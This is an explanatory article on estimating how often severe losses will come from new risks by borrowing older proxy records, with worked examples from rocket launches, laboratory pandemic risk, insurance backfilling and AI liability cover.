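# Estimating the frequency of severe losses from a new risk by using older proxy records

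## What a loss-frequency estimate is, and what an empty record can say

A loss-frequency estimate is a figure for how often losses above a given size will occur. For an old risk, such as hurricanes in Florida, analysts can start from past losses. A new risk, such as a three-year-old technology, a kind of insurance cover that no company has sold before, or a catastrophic accident with an AI system, has few past losses or none. Analysts therefore often take the record of an older risk that seems similar, adjust it, and derive the new risk's frequency from the adjusted figures. The older record is called a proxy series, and the result is called a proxy estimate.

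This situation is common in insurance. In *Captive solutions for complex risks in the absence of extensive loss history*, the consulting actuaries Feinberg and Starnes (2024) describe firms that want to insure themselves against an emerging risk when neither the firm nor its industry has any loss statistics. They suggest that if no court has yet awarded damages for the risk, similar lawsuits in related industries may be relevant. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that systematic claim histories do not yet exist for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, so their insurers face the same problem. Even old perils can have too few recorded losses. Reiss (2018), a risk analyst at the catastrophe-modelling firm AIR Worldwide, objects to using historical losses alone for rare and severe events. Her firm sells the alternative, but her reasons are sound: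 events are few, losses swing widely and randomly between years, exposure has changed since, and past losses are no guide to new perils.

### The curve that insurers, regulators and planners need

Frequency is the expected number of loss events above a stated size per year, or per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of activity that could produce a loss, such as reactor-years, flights or systems in use. Severity is the size of a loss once an event has happened. Multiplying frequency by severity gives an expected loss. Feinberg and Starnes point out that the size of a business can affect either factor. If claims arise from one worker's action at one site, a large construction company will have more claims than a small one, though each claim may cost about the same. If damages depend on a company's cumulative operations, each claim may be larger for a larger company. *Underwriting the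 Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for AI insurance, also multiplies frequency by severity, and measures exposure by usage, such as the number of calls to a model.

An expected loss is a starting point for a premium, but it leaves out too much for most other purposes. A risk that costs $10m every year has the same average loss as one that costs $10bn once in a thousand years, but only the $10bn loss is likely to bankrupt an insurer. Users of an estimate therefore need a whole curve, which gives the chance of a loss of at least each size within a year. This chance is called the exceedance probability. The return period is one divided by the exceedance probability, so a 1-in-200-year loss has an exceedance probability of 0.5%.

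*Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) builds a small curve of this kind from five illustrative hurricanes:

| Hurricane category | Yearly chance | Loss | Chance of a loss at least this large | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.003 | 15 million | 0.0030 | 333 years |
| 4 | 0.006 | 8 million | 0.0090 | 111 years |
| 3 | 0.011 | 5 million | 0.0199 | 50 years |
| 2 | 0.030 | 3 million | 0.0493 | 20 years |
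| 1 | 0.040 | 1 million | 0.0873 | 11 years |

Each figure in the fourth column is one minus the product of the chances that each hurricane of that size or larger does not occur. For category 3 this is 1 − 0.997 × 0.994 × 0.989 = 0.0199. The average annual loss, which is the sum of each chance times its loss, is 278,000. A 50-year loss is one with a 2% chance of occurring in any year, not one that occurs every 50 years. The chance that it occurs at least once in any given 50 years is about 64%.

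Different users need different figures from the curve. Wilkins, in *Do Actuaries Dream of Cyber Cats?*, a guide from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, matches the average annual loss to the pricing of ordinary policies. Reinsurers, who insure insurers, look at the chance that a single event exceeds some amount. Those who set capital requirements look at the chance that a year's total losses exceed some amount, often at the 1-in-200 level. EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* gives the European legal rule that an insurer's capital must correspond to its Value-at-Risk at 99.5% confidence over one year, the loss it should exceed in only one year out of 200. Planners of flood defences and reservoirs also use exceedance probabilities. AI law already has a size threshold, but no probability attached to it. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a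 catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in property damage or loss, from a single incident involving an advanced AI model.

### The standard model

Most such curves rest on a compound Poisson model. Loss events arrive at random, independently of each other, at a constant average rate of λ a year. Each event then draws a size X from a severity distribution, and the draw does not depend on how many events there are. The chance of exactly n events in a year is

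P(N = n) = e^(−λ) λ^n / n!

and the year's total loss is the sum of the N sizes, with an expected value of λ times the average size. Losses above any chosen size x form a Poisson process of their own, with the lower rate

λ(x) = λ · P(X > x).

If single events with losses above x occur at an average rate of λ(x) a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−λ(x)). This is the exceedance probability for single events. It is almost equal to the rate when the rate is low, so a rate of 0.005 a year gives a yearly chance of 0.499%. The difference grows as the rate rises. An average of one event a year gives a 63% chance of at least one, because some years have two or more and others have none.

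New technologies strain the model's independence assumption more than any other. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) considers insurers whose clients all rely on one AI model from an outside supplier. When that model fails, every client has a claim at the same moment. This is accumulation, in which one shared cause produces many losses at once. The compound Poisson model can still accommodate it if the analyst counts the supplier's failure as a single event with a very large severity, but the tail will be far too thin if the analyst counts each client's claim as a separate event. The analyst therefore has to define an event before counting, and Wilkins reports that the cyber insurance market is still discussing where one event ends and the next begins.

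### What an empty record proves

Suppose that a new risk has produced no loss above the chosen size in T years. Under the Poisson model the chance of such a run is e^(−λT). High rates make the run improbable, and at some point too improbable to believe. The usual convention puts that point at 5%. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 and solving for the rate gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / T = 2.996 / T ≈ 3 / T.

This is the 95% upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call it the rule of three. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) traces it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on medical data, where the number of patients, n, takes the place of T. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of an operation with a zero complication rate. A hundred patients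 without a complication are compatible with a risk of 3%.

The rule requires very long records for severe losses. Three loss-free years exclude only rates above about one a year, and ten exclude only rates above 0.3. It takes about 600 loss-free years to show that a loss is rarer than the 1-in-200 level of European insurance law, and about 3,000 to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. Changing the confidence level does not solve this problem. Three loss-free years give an upper bound of 0.23 a year at 50% confidence, a level that the car industry sometimes accepts for components, and 1.5 a year at 99%.

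Counting exposure instead of years enlarges the record, since a thousand systems running for three years make 3,000 system-years, but the record can still be too small to show that a rate is low. Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much exposure self-driving cars would need. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Google's test fleet had by then covered 1.3 million miles with no deaths. By the rule of three, this excluded only rates above about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly 200 times the human rate.

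Counting exposure helps estimate the rate per car or per system, but not the total rate across all of them. If 3,000 loss-free system-years show that each system causes fewer than one severe loss per thousand years, a thousand systems together could still cause up to one a year, which is the same bound that the three calendar years gave. Systems that share a supplier also can't be treated as independent trials.

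The bound also assumes that the rate has been constant and will remain so. Suppose use of a technology doubles every year, so exposure over the three loss-free years was 1, 2 and 4 units. The record covers 7 units, and the bound is 3/7 of a loss per unit. Next year's exposure is 8 units, so the bound for that year is about 3.4 losses instead of one. If safeguards have weakened or users have moved on to more dangerous tasks, even this figure is too low.

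The bound is the highest rate that the data do not exclude at the chosen confidence level, not an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower. Quigley and colleagues add that multiplying several such bounds together compounds their pessimism well beyond the 5% that each one allows. For a best guess after n trials without an event, they propose 2/(5n), which they derive by minimizing the largest expected error. Applied to years, this gives 0.13 a year after three loss-free years. The data contribute only the 3 in that calculation. The factor of two-fifths comes from the statistician's criterion and would be the same for meteorites as for software failures. A more informative estimate requires information from other sources.

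### A running example, and the steps of a proxy estimate

The example used throughout is invented, including its numbers. A new risk has a 3-year record with no loss above $1bn. An older risk, the proxy, has had 12 losses above $1bn in 40 years, a rate of 0.30 a year. Its tail index, the exponent that governs how fast the frequency of losses falls as their size rises, is 1.2. A lower index means a heavier tail. At 1.2, each doubling of the size divides the frequency by 2^1.2, or about 2.3.

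If the new risk had the same rate as the proxy, the chance of three loss-free years would be e^(−0.9), or 41%. At a tenth of that rate it would be 91%, and at a hundredth 99%. Three loss-free years would be unsurprising at any of these rates, so the new risk's own record hardly helps to decide between a billion-dollar loss every three years and one every three centuries. Almost everything in the estimate will therefore come from the proxy.

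The proxy's rate of 0.30 a year is itself uncertain. It is based on only 12 events, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.52. Twelve events are also too few to show how large very rare losses would be. The technical guide to the software package aggregate gives the formula for finding a loss by its return period in a compound Poisson model. With 0.30 events a year, the 1-in-200-year loss is the size that about one event in 60 exceeds.

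Getting from these figures to a curve for the new risk takes several steps, in this order:

1. Choose the proxy, and argue that its losses come about in a similar way.
2. Fill in the years before a record begins with values derived from an older series, which is known as backfilling.
3. Adjust the old events for changes in exposure, safeguards and reporting.
4. Extrapolate from the losses in the record to larger ones that it does not contain.
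5. Weight the evidence. Each proxy observation gets a discount weight, a number between 0 and 1 for how much it counts compared with a direct one, and the analyst updates the resulting rate on the new risk's loss-free years.
6. Check the method against cases in which later events have shown whether a proxy estimate was right.
7. Stress-test whatever nobody can check, including the possibility of events that nobody has imagined.

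All of this rests on two assumptions. The first, the relevance assumption, is that the proxy and the new risk produce losses in similar enough ways for one to inform the other. *Credibility Procedures* (2013), a professional standard for American actuaries from the Actuarial Standards Board, distinguishes "subject experience", the data on the risk in question, from "relevant experience", which may include data from elsewhere that the actuary judges to be predictive. The borrowed data should resemble the subject experience in features such as coverage, frequency and severity. If they do not, and cannot be adjusted to do so, the actuary should not use them. This test is awkward to apply to a new risk because the subject experience is missing, so the case for similarity has to rest on an argument about causes.

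A proxy record can also be relevant to the severity of losses but not to their frequency. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* uses outside loss records, including cyber claims, to check the scale of severities, but explicitly avoids taking event frequencies from them. This is defensible because restoring a company's data may well cost much the same whether a criminal or a faulty AI agent destroyed it, but there is no similar link between how often each does so. In the running example, this would mean keeping the tail index of 1.2 and discarding the 0.30, which leaves the frequency question unresolved.

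The stationarity assumption is that the process behind the losses, after stated adjustments, does not change over time. Twelve losses in 40 years give a rate of 0.30 a year whether they came evenly or all in the first decade, but that average is a forecast only under this assumption. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that AI will evolve so fast that actuarial tables for it, once they exist, will quickly become outdated. A longer record gives a more precise estimate, but the process is more likely to have changed over that time. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock use, estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events. At 0.30 a year, that means 320 years of records, and hardly any process that produces billion-dollar losses has stayed the same for that long.

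## Choosing the proxy and arguing that it is relevant

Proxies differ in what they share with the new risk. Some involve the same harm from an older cause, such as influenza pandemics that began in nature, which can stand in for one that begins with a laboratory accident. Others are earlier forms of the same technology, such as the previous model of a rocket. A proxy may also come from another industry with the same failure mechanism. Batteries in electric cars and in electric aircraft, for example, can both catch fire when one cell overheats and heats its neighbours. When nothing closer exists, analysts use a broad class of comparable ventures, such as the first flights of all new rockets.

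The choice of proxy depends partly on whether the analyst needs to estimate frequency or severity. Past pandemics are a good guide to how many people a new influenza strain could infect, since it would spread through the same kind of population by the same route, but they do not show how often laboratories have accidents. Laboratory records are evidence of how often containment fails. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, American laboratories reported 11 infections of their workers with dangerous pathogens between 2004 and 2010, with no deaths and no spread to anyone else. Because these pathogens rarely pass between people, the records cannot show how much harm a contagious one would do.

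Earlier forms of a technology can inform estimates of both frequency and severity, as long as the new form has not changed too much. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American rocket launches, tries to define how much change is too much in its draft guidance, *Probability of Failure Analysis*. The guidance treats a redesigned joint or a refined guidance algorithm as a minor change that leaves old flights relevant. A new type of propulsion or a new developer can make them less relevant or useless. A product can also change significantly while keeping its name. For example, the FAA counts the step from version 1.0 to 1.1 of SpaceX's Falcon 9 as a significant upgrade.

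A shared mechanism mostly helps to explain how a loss would start, but how often it starts depends on conditions that differ between industries, such as the number of battery cells and how often someone inspects them. A broad class of losses provides enough events to estimate a frequency, but their causes are so mixed that an analyst can hardly tell which ones the new risk shares.

### One risk belongs to many classes

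A new company's first rocket can be classed with all rockets, with rockets on their first flight, with rockets from new companies, and perhaps with rockets that have untried engines. Each class has its own failure rate, and the data do not show which rate applies to the new rocket. This is the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn described in the nineteenth century. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This advice is of limited help because narrowing a class removes observations, eventually leaving too few for reliable statistics.

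Under American launch law, the operator of a new rocket must estimate the danger to the public before the rocket has any flight record. Section 450.131 of the federal regulations says that the estimate for a vehicle with fewer than two flights must "account for the outcome of all previous flights" by any vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". The regulation doesn't define what counts as similar, but the FAA's guidance lists the vehicle's design, how rigorously the developer looks for weaknesses before flight, and the maturity of the developer's safety organisation. An operator may weight each earlier flight by its similarity.

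The FAA has published failure rates for several such classes. Its *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) used launches worldwide from 1980 to 2002. Its draft *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure* (2025) has a larger set covering the first two flights of new vehicles by new operators. It divides that set by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new.

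| Guidance | Class of launches | Failures | Launches | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Developers with no earlier successful launch | 8 | 11 | 73% |
| 2005 | Experienced developers | 5 | 18 | 28% |
| 2025 draft | New vehicles of new operators, first two flights | 19 | 67 | 28% |
| 2025 draft | "High" subgroup | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| 2025 draft | "Medium" subgroup | 4 | 27 | 15% |
| 2025 draft | "Low" subgroup | 5 | 26 | 19% |

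The 28% failure rate for experienced developers in 2005 is the same as the rate for new operators in the later draft. The failure rate for newcomers' rockets is either 73% or 28%, depending on how the FAA defined a newcomer. Within the later set, the rate ranges from 15% to 71%.

To decide whether a subgroup deserves its own rate, the draft guidance turns each count into a probability distribution for the true failure rate. For r failures and s successes, this is a beta distribution with parameters r + 0.5 and s + 0.5. The curve for the "high" subgroup barely overlaps the others. The "medium" and "low" curves overlap so much that the FAA does not consider those subgroups distinct, and the "medium" group actually failed less often than the "low" one. Anyone who tries enough ways of splitting 67 flights will find a group that looks unusual, so the FAA also asks for a logical reason behind each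 split. For example, it says that nobody should separate flights 4, 8, 12 and 16 from the rest.

Work for NASA by Williams, Ross and Nieberding on vehicles that have not yet flown gives a plausible reason to split by experience. They found that faulty human interactions, rather than unreliable components, had caused most past launch failures. If so, a rocket's builder matters more than its components. The "high" rate is still imprecise because it comes from only 14 launches, 10 of which failed. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 92%, compared with 18% to 41% for all 67 flights.

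In 2005 the FAA allowed for this imprecision by cautiously setting its baseline failure probability for a new vehicle at the upper end of a 60% confidence interval, which leaves a 20% chance that the true rate is higher. Eight failures in 11 launches then give a baseline of about 86%, and five in 18 give about 40%. In 2000 the agency had proposed a failure probability of 0.31 for the first 15 flights of every vehicle, whoever built it. Judging by the launch record at the time, that figure would have been far too low for newcomers.

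### Transferring only what the differences leave unchanged

In papers from 2011 onwards, the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have given a formal account of when a result from one population holds in another, a property they call transportability. The analyst first draws a diagram of the causes of the outcome, then marks each variable that behaves differently in the two populations. Leaving a variable unmarked is a claim that the same mechanism governs it in both.

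If none of the marked differences can affect a quantity, it transfers as it stands. If they affect losses only by changing how common some measured characteristic z is, the analyst can take the loss rate for each value of z from the proxy and reweight:

P*(loss) = Σ P(loss | z) · P*(z),

where the sum runs over all values of z and the asterisk marks the new domain. If a difference changes the loss rate itself, or works through something that nobody has measured, the proxy alone cannot supply the rate, however long its record.

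This formula is convenient for new risks because it needs nothing from their missing loss records. P*(z) describes exposure, which people often know before any loss has occurred. Suppose an insurer covers ten flights of new rockets by new operators next year, six of the kind in the FAA's "high" subgroup and two each of the "medium" and "low" kinds. The overall rate of 28% predicts 2.8 failures. Reweighting gives

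6 × 0.714 + 2 × 0.148 + 2 × 0.192 = 4.97,

or about five. The increase comes entirely from the mix, since only 14 of the 67 flights in the FAA's record were of the "high" kind.

The calculation assumes that next year's rockets will fail at the same rate as past ones in the same subgroup. But according to the FAA, developers who fly early and learn from failures have higher initial failure rates than those who try to remove weaknesses before launch. If more of next year's developers take the first approach, the rates within the subgroups will have changed too. The insurer could then split the old flights again by development method, if someone recorded it. Otherwise, the estimate of five failures depends on the assumption that the rates within the subgroups haven't changed, which is probably false.

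Reweighting can also introduce an error where there was none. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine applying the results of a Los Angeles trial to New York. If New Yorkers are older and the treatment's effect varies with age, the analyst should reweight by age. In another version, the cities have the same age distribution but differ in how well people speak English, and the trial recorded only English skill, which varies with age. English skill doesn't change the treatment's effect, so the Los Angeles result already holds in New York, and reweighting by English skill would make it wrong. The figures for English skill look the same in both cases, so the analyst has to know what causes the difference between the cities to decide whether to reweight.

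An analyst may need a different proxy for each part of a causal chain. For a winged vehicle returning from orbit, the FAA's guidance allows an operator to use capsule records for the stage of highest stress and leave them out for the glide, since capsules do not glide.

### The dispute over modified influenza viruses

In the early 2010s, researchers modified H5N1 bird influenza so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as a model for human infection. Critics feared that such a virus could escape and start a pandemic. No infections from this work were on record, so estimates of its danger had to start from accidents at other laboratories.

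Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported a pause in funding. Using American accident reports for 2004 to 2010, they divided 4 infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, by 2,044 laboratory-years to get an infection rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year. They considered this a minimum because the laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, while the 4 infections did not. They then multiplied this rate by the chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak, which influenza models put at 5% to 60%, and got a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

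They also tried a second record, from laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which had 3 infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker-year. From this they estimated a pandemic risk of 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year. For severity, they used the share of the population that past pandemics had infected, 24% to 38%, and fatality rates from 1% to 60%, and estimated 2 million to 1.4 billion possible deaths. The lower figure looks like a mistake, since a 1% fatality rate with 24% of the population infected would mean about 17 million deaths. Each step of the estimate has its own proxy, much as it would under Pearl and Bareinboim's approach.

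The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose Rotterdam laboratory had done some of the ferret experiments, started from the same American reports in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He pointed out that none of the 11 reported infections involved a virus, and therefore put the rate for viruses below 1 in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.05%, and below 1 in 70,000 worker-years. He then reduced the per-worker rate to account for his laboratory's precautions and arrived at less than one infection per million years among the ten people with access. After further reductions for the chance of spread, he expected an infection to pass to someone else far less than once in 33 billion years.

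Per laboratory-year, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table breaks this down into Fouchier's separate choices.

| Fouchier's choice | Divides the estimate by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Count only viral infections, and treat none as "fewer than one" | 4 | Same accident reports |
| Count per worker, for a laboratory of 10 people instead of the average 34 | 3.4 | Same accident reports |
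| Airtight cabinets, training, work in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination of workers | 2.9 | 65% efficacy in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | 80% efficacy |
| Less virus shed by treated workers | 100 | Assumption, with reference to earlier studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | At most one contact instead of about 100 |
| Weaker spread than pandemic strains | 2 | Judgement from ferret experiments |

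Different readings of the accident record account for a factor of only about 14. The remaining factor of nearly 3 million comes from adjustments for precautions and for the virus itself, so two parties can agree on a proxy and still disagree about most of what determines the result.

Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), kept their minimum of 0.2% and did not offer a new pandemic estimate. They objected that Fouchier had removed bacterial infections from the count but left bacterial laboratories in the exposure. They knew of no evidence that bacteriology laboratories have more accidents than virology laboratories at the same safety level. They also listed infections with viruses or other agents in or from high-containment laboratories in five other places, including Singapore and Taiwan. Zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years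 do not show that the rate is below 1/2,044, which was Fouchier's figure. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/2,044, or 0.15%, which is three times that figure and about three quarters of the original 0.2%. Even this bound is too low, because not all of those laboratory-years involved work with viruses at level 3. If fewer than about 1,500 did, zero viral infections would be compatible with a rate of 0.2%.

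Lipsitch and Inglesby's objections to the adjustments matter more, because the factors are large. They called the factor of 10 for safer equipment arbitrary. Many workers in the accident record already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so adjusting for these again counts their benefit twice. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that drugs and vaccines, where effective, would cut infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100. They also cited three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff moved dangerous material out of containment because they believed it was harmless. Precautions in the original laboratory do not protect the people who receive such material.

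Multiplying the factors also assumes that the precautions fail independently. They do not, because quarantine and post-exposure drugs both require someone to notice the exposure. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, even a perfect quarantine could reduce the chance of spread only tenfold. Fouchier's factor of 100 requires at least 99 in 100 infections to be noticed in time, and he gives no record to check this against.

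Fouchier reasonably argued that a laboratory with special equipment need not have the average accident rate. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that such measures should count for something, but wanted impartial assessors to decide how much. A later assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, summarised in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, put the yearly chance of a pandemic from accidents in all such American research at 0.002% to 0.1%. That is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, even though theirs was for a single laboratory. But it would take more than 600,000 laboratories with Fouchier's figure to reach even the bottom of Gryphon's range. Gryphon's assessment is another model, not an observation, so it cannot show who was right, but it makes Fouchier's 33 billion years look like an outlier.

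### Proxies that people choose for their outcome

A proxy with the right mechanism can still give the wrong rate if the analyst thought of it because of its losses. People remember technologies that ended in disaster. In the running example, the proxy has had 12 losses above $1bn in 40 years. Suppose the analyst chose it from ten older risks because it had the most losses, and all ten had the same underlying rate. If that rate were 0.19 a year, the worst of the ten would typically have about 12 losses by chance. The observed rate of 0.30 a year would then overstate the true rate by more than half. The usual confidence interval doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as if the analyst had chosen the proxy without regard to its losses.

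Lists of accidents have a similar problem. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) cites more than 50 documented accidental exposures to high-consequence pathogens between 1975 and 2016, including laboratory outbreaks of SARS. These show that escapes happen, but they don't yield a rate, because nobody has counted the laboratory-years without an accident. Even the number of level 3 laboratories worldwide is unknown. The foreign infections that Lipsitch and Inglesby listed in arguing against Fouchier have the same limitation.

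Choosing proxies only from surviving technologies leads to the opposite error. Imagine 100 technologies, each with a 2% yearly chance of a disaster that ends it. After 40 years, about 45 are left, none of which has had a disaster. Together they have 1,800 loss-free years, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.17% a year, less than a tenth of the true rate. The long record makes this bound look reliable, but it is too low because the sample excludes every technology that had a disaster.

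The FAA's class of "experienced" developers is partly selected for success. To qualify in 2005, a developer had to have produced at least one vehicle with an estimated failure probability of 33% or less. Using this class is reasonable when the next rocket comes from such a developer. For a newcomer, the resulting 28% would be a serious underestimate, because it leaves out companies that failed before producing such a vehicle.

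The launch regulation partly addresses this problem by requiring operators to count all previous flights in similar circumstances. Operators can still argue about which circumstances are similar, but once they have defined the class, they may not leave out its failures or its uneventful flights. An analyst without a regulator can do the same by writing down the criteria for the class before looking at any losses, then searching for forgotten members, including those that no longer exist.

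## Filling in missing years from an older series

A proxy's record often starts long before the record of the new risk, so analysts use it to fill in the missing early years. Investors use share indices for the United States, which begin in the 1920s, to extend those for emerging markets, which begin in the late 1980s. Hydrologists use records from an old gauge on one river to estimate flows on a nearby river before its newer gauge was installed.

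The easy alternative, using only the years that both records cover, may discard the only crash or drought in the data. It also limits the choice of methods. Page (2013), in *How to Combine Long and Short Return Histories Efficiently*, points out that many standard techniques, including the historical measurement of tail risk, need a full history for every asset.

### Fitting a line to the shared years

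Backfilling needs shared years in which both series vary. The running example has no such years because the new risk has had no losses above $1bn. Suppose an insurer has sold an old kind of cover for 40 years and a new kind for the last 10. In the 10 shared years, yearly claims averaged $100m on the old cover (standard deviation $40m) and $50m on the new cover (standard deviation $20m), with a correlation of 0.7 between the two. Over all 40 years, yearly claims on the old cover averaged $120m (standard deviation $50m).

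The insurer first regresses the new series (Y) on the old one (X) over the shared years. The slope is

β = r · s_Y / s_X = 0.7 × 20/40 = 0.35,

where r is the correlation and s a standard deviation. It then applies the fitted line to each earlier year t:

Ŷ_t = m_Y + β · (X_t − m_X),

where m_Y and m_X are the averages over the shared years. If the old cover cost $220m in some early year, the line puts the new cover at 50 + 0.35 × 120 = $92m.

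The same slope can correct the average and the variance without filling in single years. Stambaugh (1997), in *Analyzing Investments Whose Histories Differ in Length*, brought this approach to finance. Portfolio Optimizer's *Managing Missing Asset Returns in Portfolio Analysis and Optimization* sets out his formulas, which for two series reduce to

μ̂_Y = m_Y + β · (M_X − m_X)

σ̂²_Y = s²_Y + β² · (S²_X − s²_X),

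with capital letters for the whole of the long record. The new cover's average rises from $50m to $57m, and its standard deviation from $20m to $22.6m. The shared decade was mild for the old cover, so it was probably mild for the new one too. Hydrologists had been using the formula for the average since the 1960s.

All of this assumes that the slope was the same before the new record began, which cannot be tested with the shared years. According to Portfolio Optimizer, Page himself considered this assumption not necessarily realistic.

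### Why fitted values hide severe losses

A regression line gives the best guess for each individual year, in that it minimizes the squared errors. But claims on the new cover also vary for reasons unrelated to claims on the old one, and the line leaves this variation out. Fitted values therefore have only r times the true standard deviation, where r is the correlation between the two series. At a correlation of 0.7, they keep 49% of the variance.

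If losses follow a normal distribution, the true 1-in-100 loss lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average. The backfilled 1-in-100 loss lies only 0.7 × 2.33 = 1.63 true standard deviations above it. Real losses exceed that level in 5.2% of years, or about one year in 19. An insurer that set its capital at the backfilled 1-in-200 level would exhaust it about one year in 28.

| Correlation | Share of variance kept | How often real losses exceed the backfilled 1-in-100 level | How rare a true 1-in-100 loss looks in the backfilled years |
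|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 1 year in 8 | 1 in 610,000 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 1 year in 19 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1 year in 55 | 1 in 205 |

The real years in a combined record reduce the problem, but not by much. In *A Comparison of Four Streamflow Record Extension Techniques*, Hirsch (1982) calculated that with 10 real years, 50 filled ones and a correlation of 0.7, the combined record has on average 63% of the true variance. Hirsch was studying droughts, so his severe events are the lowest values. In 2,000 simulated records of this kind, the lowest of the 60 values should have been 2.32 standard deviations below the average, but with regression it was only 1.84 below.

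Catastrophe losses are rarely normally distributed. With the running example's tail index of 1.2, they don't have a finite variance, so a correlation between raw losses would mean little. Analysts can take logarithms first, as Hirsch did with real river flows, but the shrinkage then raises the tail index. If the logarithms have equal spread and a correlation of 0.7, the fitted losses have a tail index of 1.2/0.7, or 1.71. A loss ten times larger would then look 52 times rarer when it is actually 16 times rarer, and the error grows with the size of the loss.

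### Putting the scatter back

Adding random noise to each fitted value restores the variance on average. The noise has the same standard deviation as the scatter around the line, s_Y·√(1 − r²). In the insurer's case that is $14.3m, so the $92m becomes $92m plus or minus a random amount. Hirsch objected that two analysts with the same data would produce different records. His noise was also normal and independent from month to month, whereas the river flows were neither. When he tested the method on real rivers, it made one-month droughts too severe and six-month droughts too mild.

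Page proposed recycling the actual scatter instead. As Portfolio Optimizer describes the method, the analyst calculates the residual for each shared year s,

R_s = Y_s − Ŷ_s,

and then fills each missing year t with

Y_t = Ŷ_t + R_s,

drawing s at random each time. If the scatter is lopsided or has fat tails, the backfilled years inherit some of that.

Portfolio Optimizer repeated Page's experiment, which hides the known returns of emerging-market shares for 1988 to early 1998, backfills them from American shares 10,000 times and compares the results with the real returns. The real returns had a kurtosis, which measures how fat the tails are, of 3.83, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. Backfilling with normal noise gave 3.11, and backfilling with recycled residuals gave 3.24. Portfolio Optimizer concludes that recycling properly recovers fat tails, but recycling recovered less than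 a third of the excess over 3. Both methods also put the average monthly return at 2.2%, when it was actually 1.5%.

Recycling residuals limits how severe the filled-in losses can be, because it can never add a deviation larger than the worst one in the shared years. Ten shared years supply only ten yearly residuals. Drawing them at random also gives crisis years the same scatter as quiet years.

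Hirsch restored the variance without any random numbers. His first method, MOVE.1 (for "maintenance of variance extension"), simply drops the correlation from the slope:

Ŷ_t = m_Y + (s_Y / s_X) · (X_t − m_X).

The steeper line turns the insurer's $92m into $110m. MOVE.2 has the same form but uses the long record's average and standard deviation for X, and corrected values much like Stambaugh's for Y:

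Ŷ_t = μ̂_Y + (σ̂_Y / S_X) · (X_t − M_X),

which gives about $102m.

To test the methods, Hirsch took 50 years of monthly flows from seven gauges in Virginia. He pretended that each gauge had only 10 years of data, and filled in the other 40 from each of the other six gauges. With five possible decades of overlap, this made 210 trials. Regression underestimated the severity of one-month and three-month droughts in about three quarters of the trials. The median MOVE estimates of the most severe droughts were within 2% of the true values. Picking the best-correlated neighbouring gauge cut the spread of the estimates by more than a third. OpenCDSS, water-planning software from the state of Colorado, still offers both methods.

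These rivers were easy cases, with a median correlation of 0.90. MOVE.1 would produce an equally realistic-looking record from a river unrelated to the target, because its formula doesn't include the correlation. Both versions also give the new series the same distribution shape as the proxy, so if the proxy has no extreme years, the backfilled record won't have any either.

A realistic filled-in record also looks more informative than it is. In Hirsch's simulations with 10 real and 50 filled years and a correlation of 0.7, MOVE.2 estimated the average with a typical error of 0.25 standard deviations, the same as 16 years of real data would give. Treating all 60 years as observations would therefore make the confidence interval for the average about half as wide as it should be.

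### Whether the two series go to extremes together

A correlation summarises all years, most of which are ordinary, so it does not show whether the target had a disaster when the proxy did. Suppose two series follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.7. If one is in its worst 10% of years, the other is in its own worst 10% with a probability of 47%. The probability is 27% for the worst 1% and 16% for the worst 0.1%, and it keeps falling towards zero as the threshold becomes more extreme. If the two series instead follow a joint Student t distribution with the same correlation and three degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails, the probability levels off at about 45%.

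Statisticians call that limiting probability tail dependence. If it is zero, the proxy's worst years are a poor guide to the target's, and MOVE will fill in disasters for years that may have had none. A high value means that the proxy's disasters are stronger evidence of disasters in the target than the correlation suggests. Ten shared years are too few to tell the two cases apart, because they contain perhaps one bad year.

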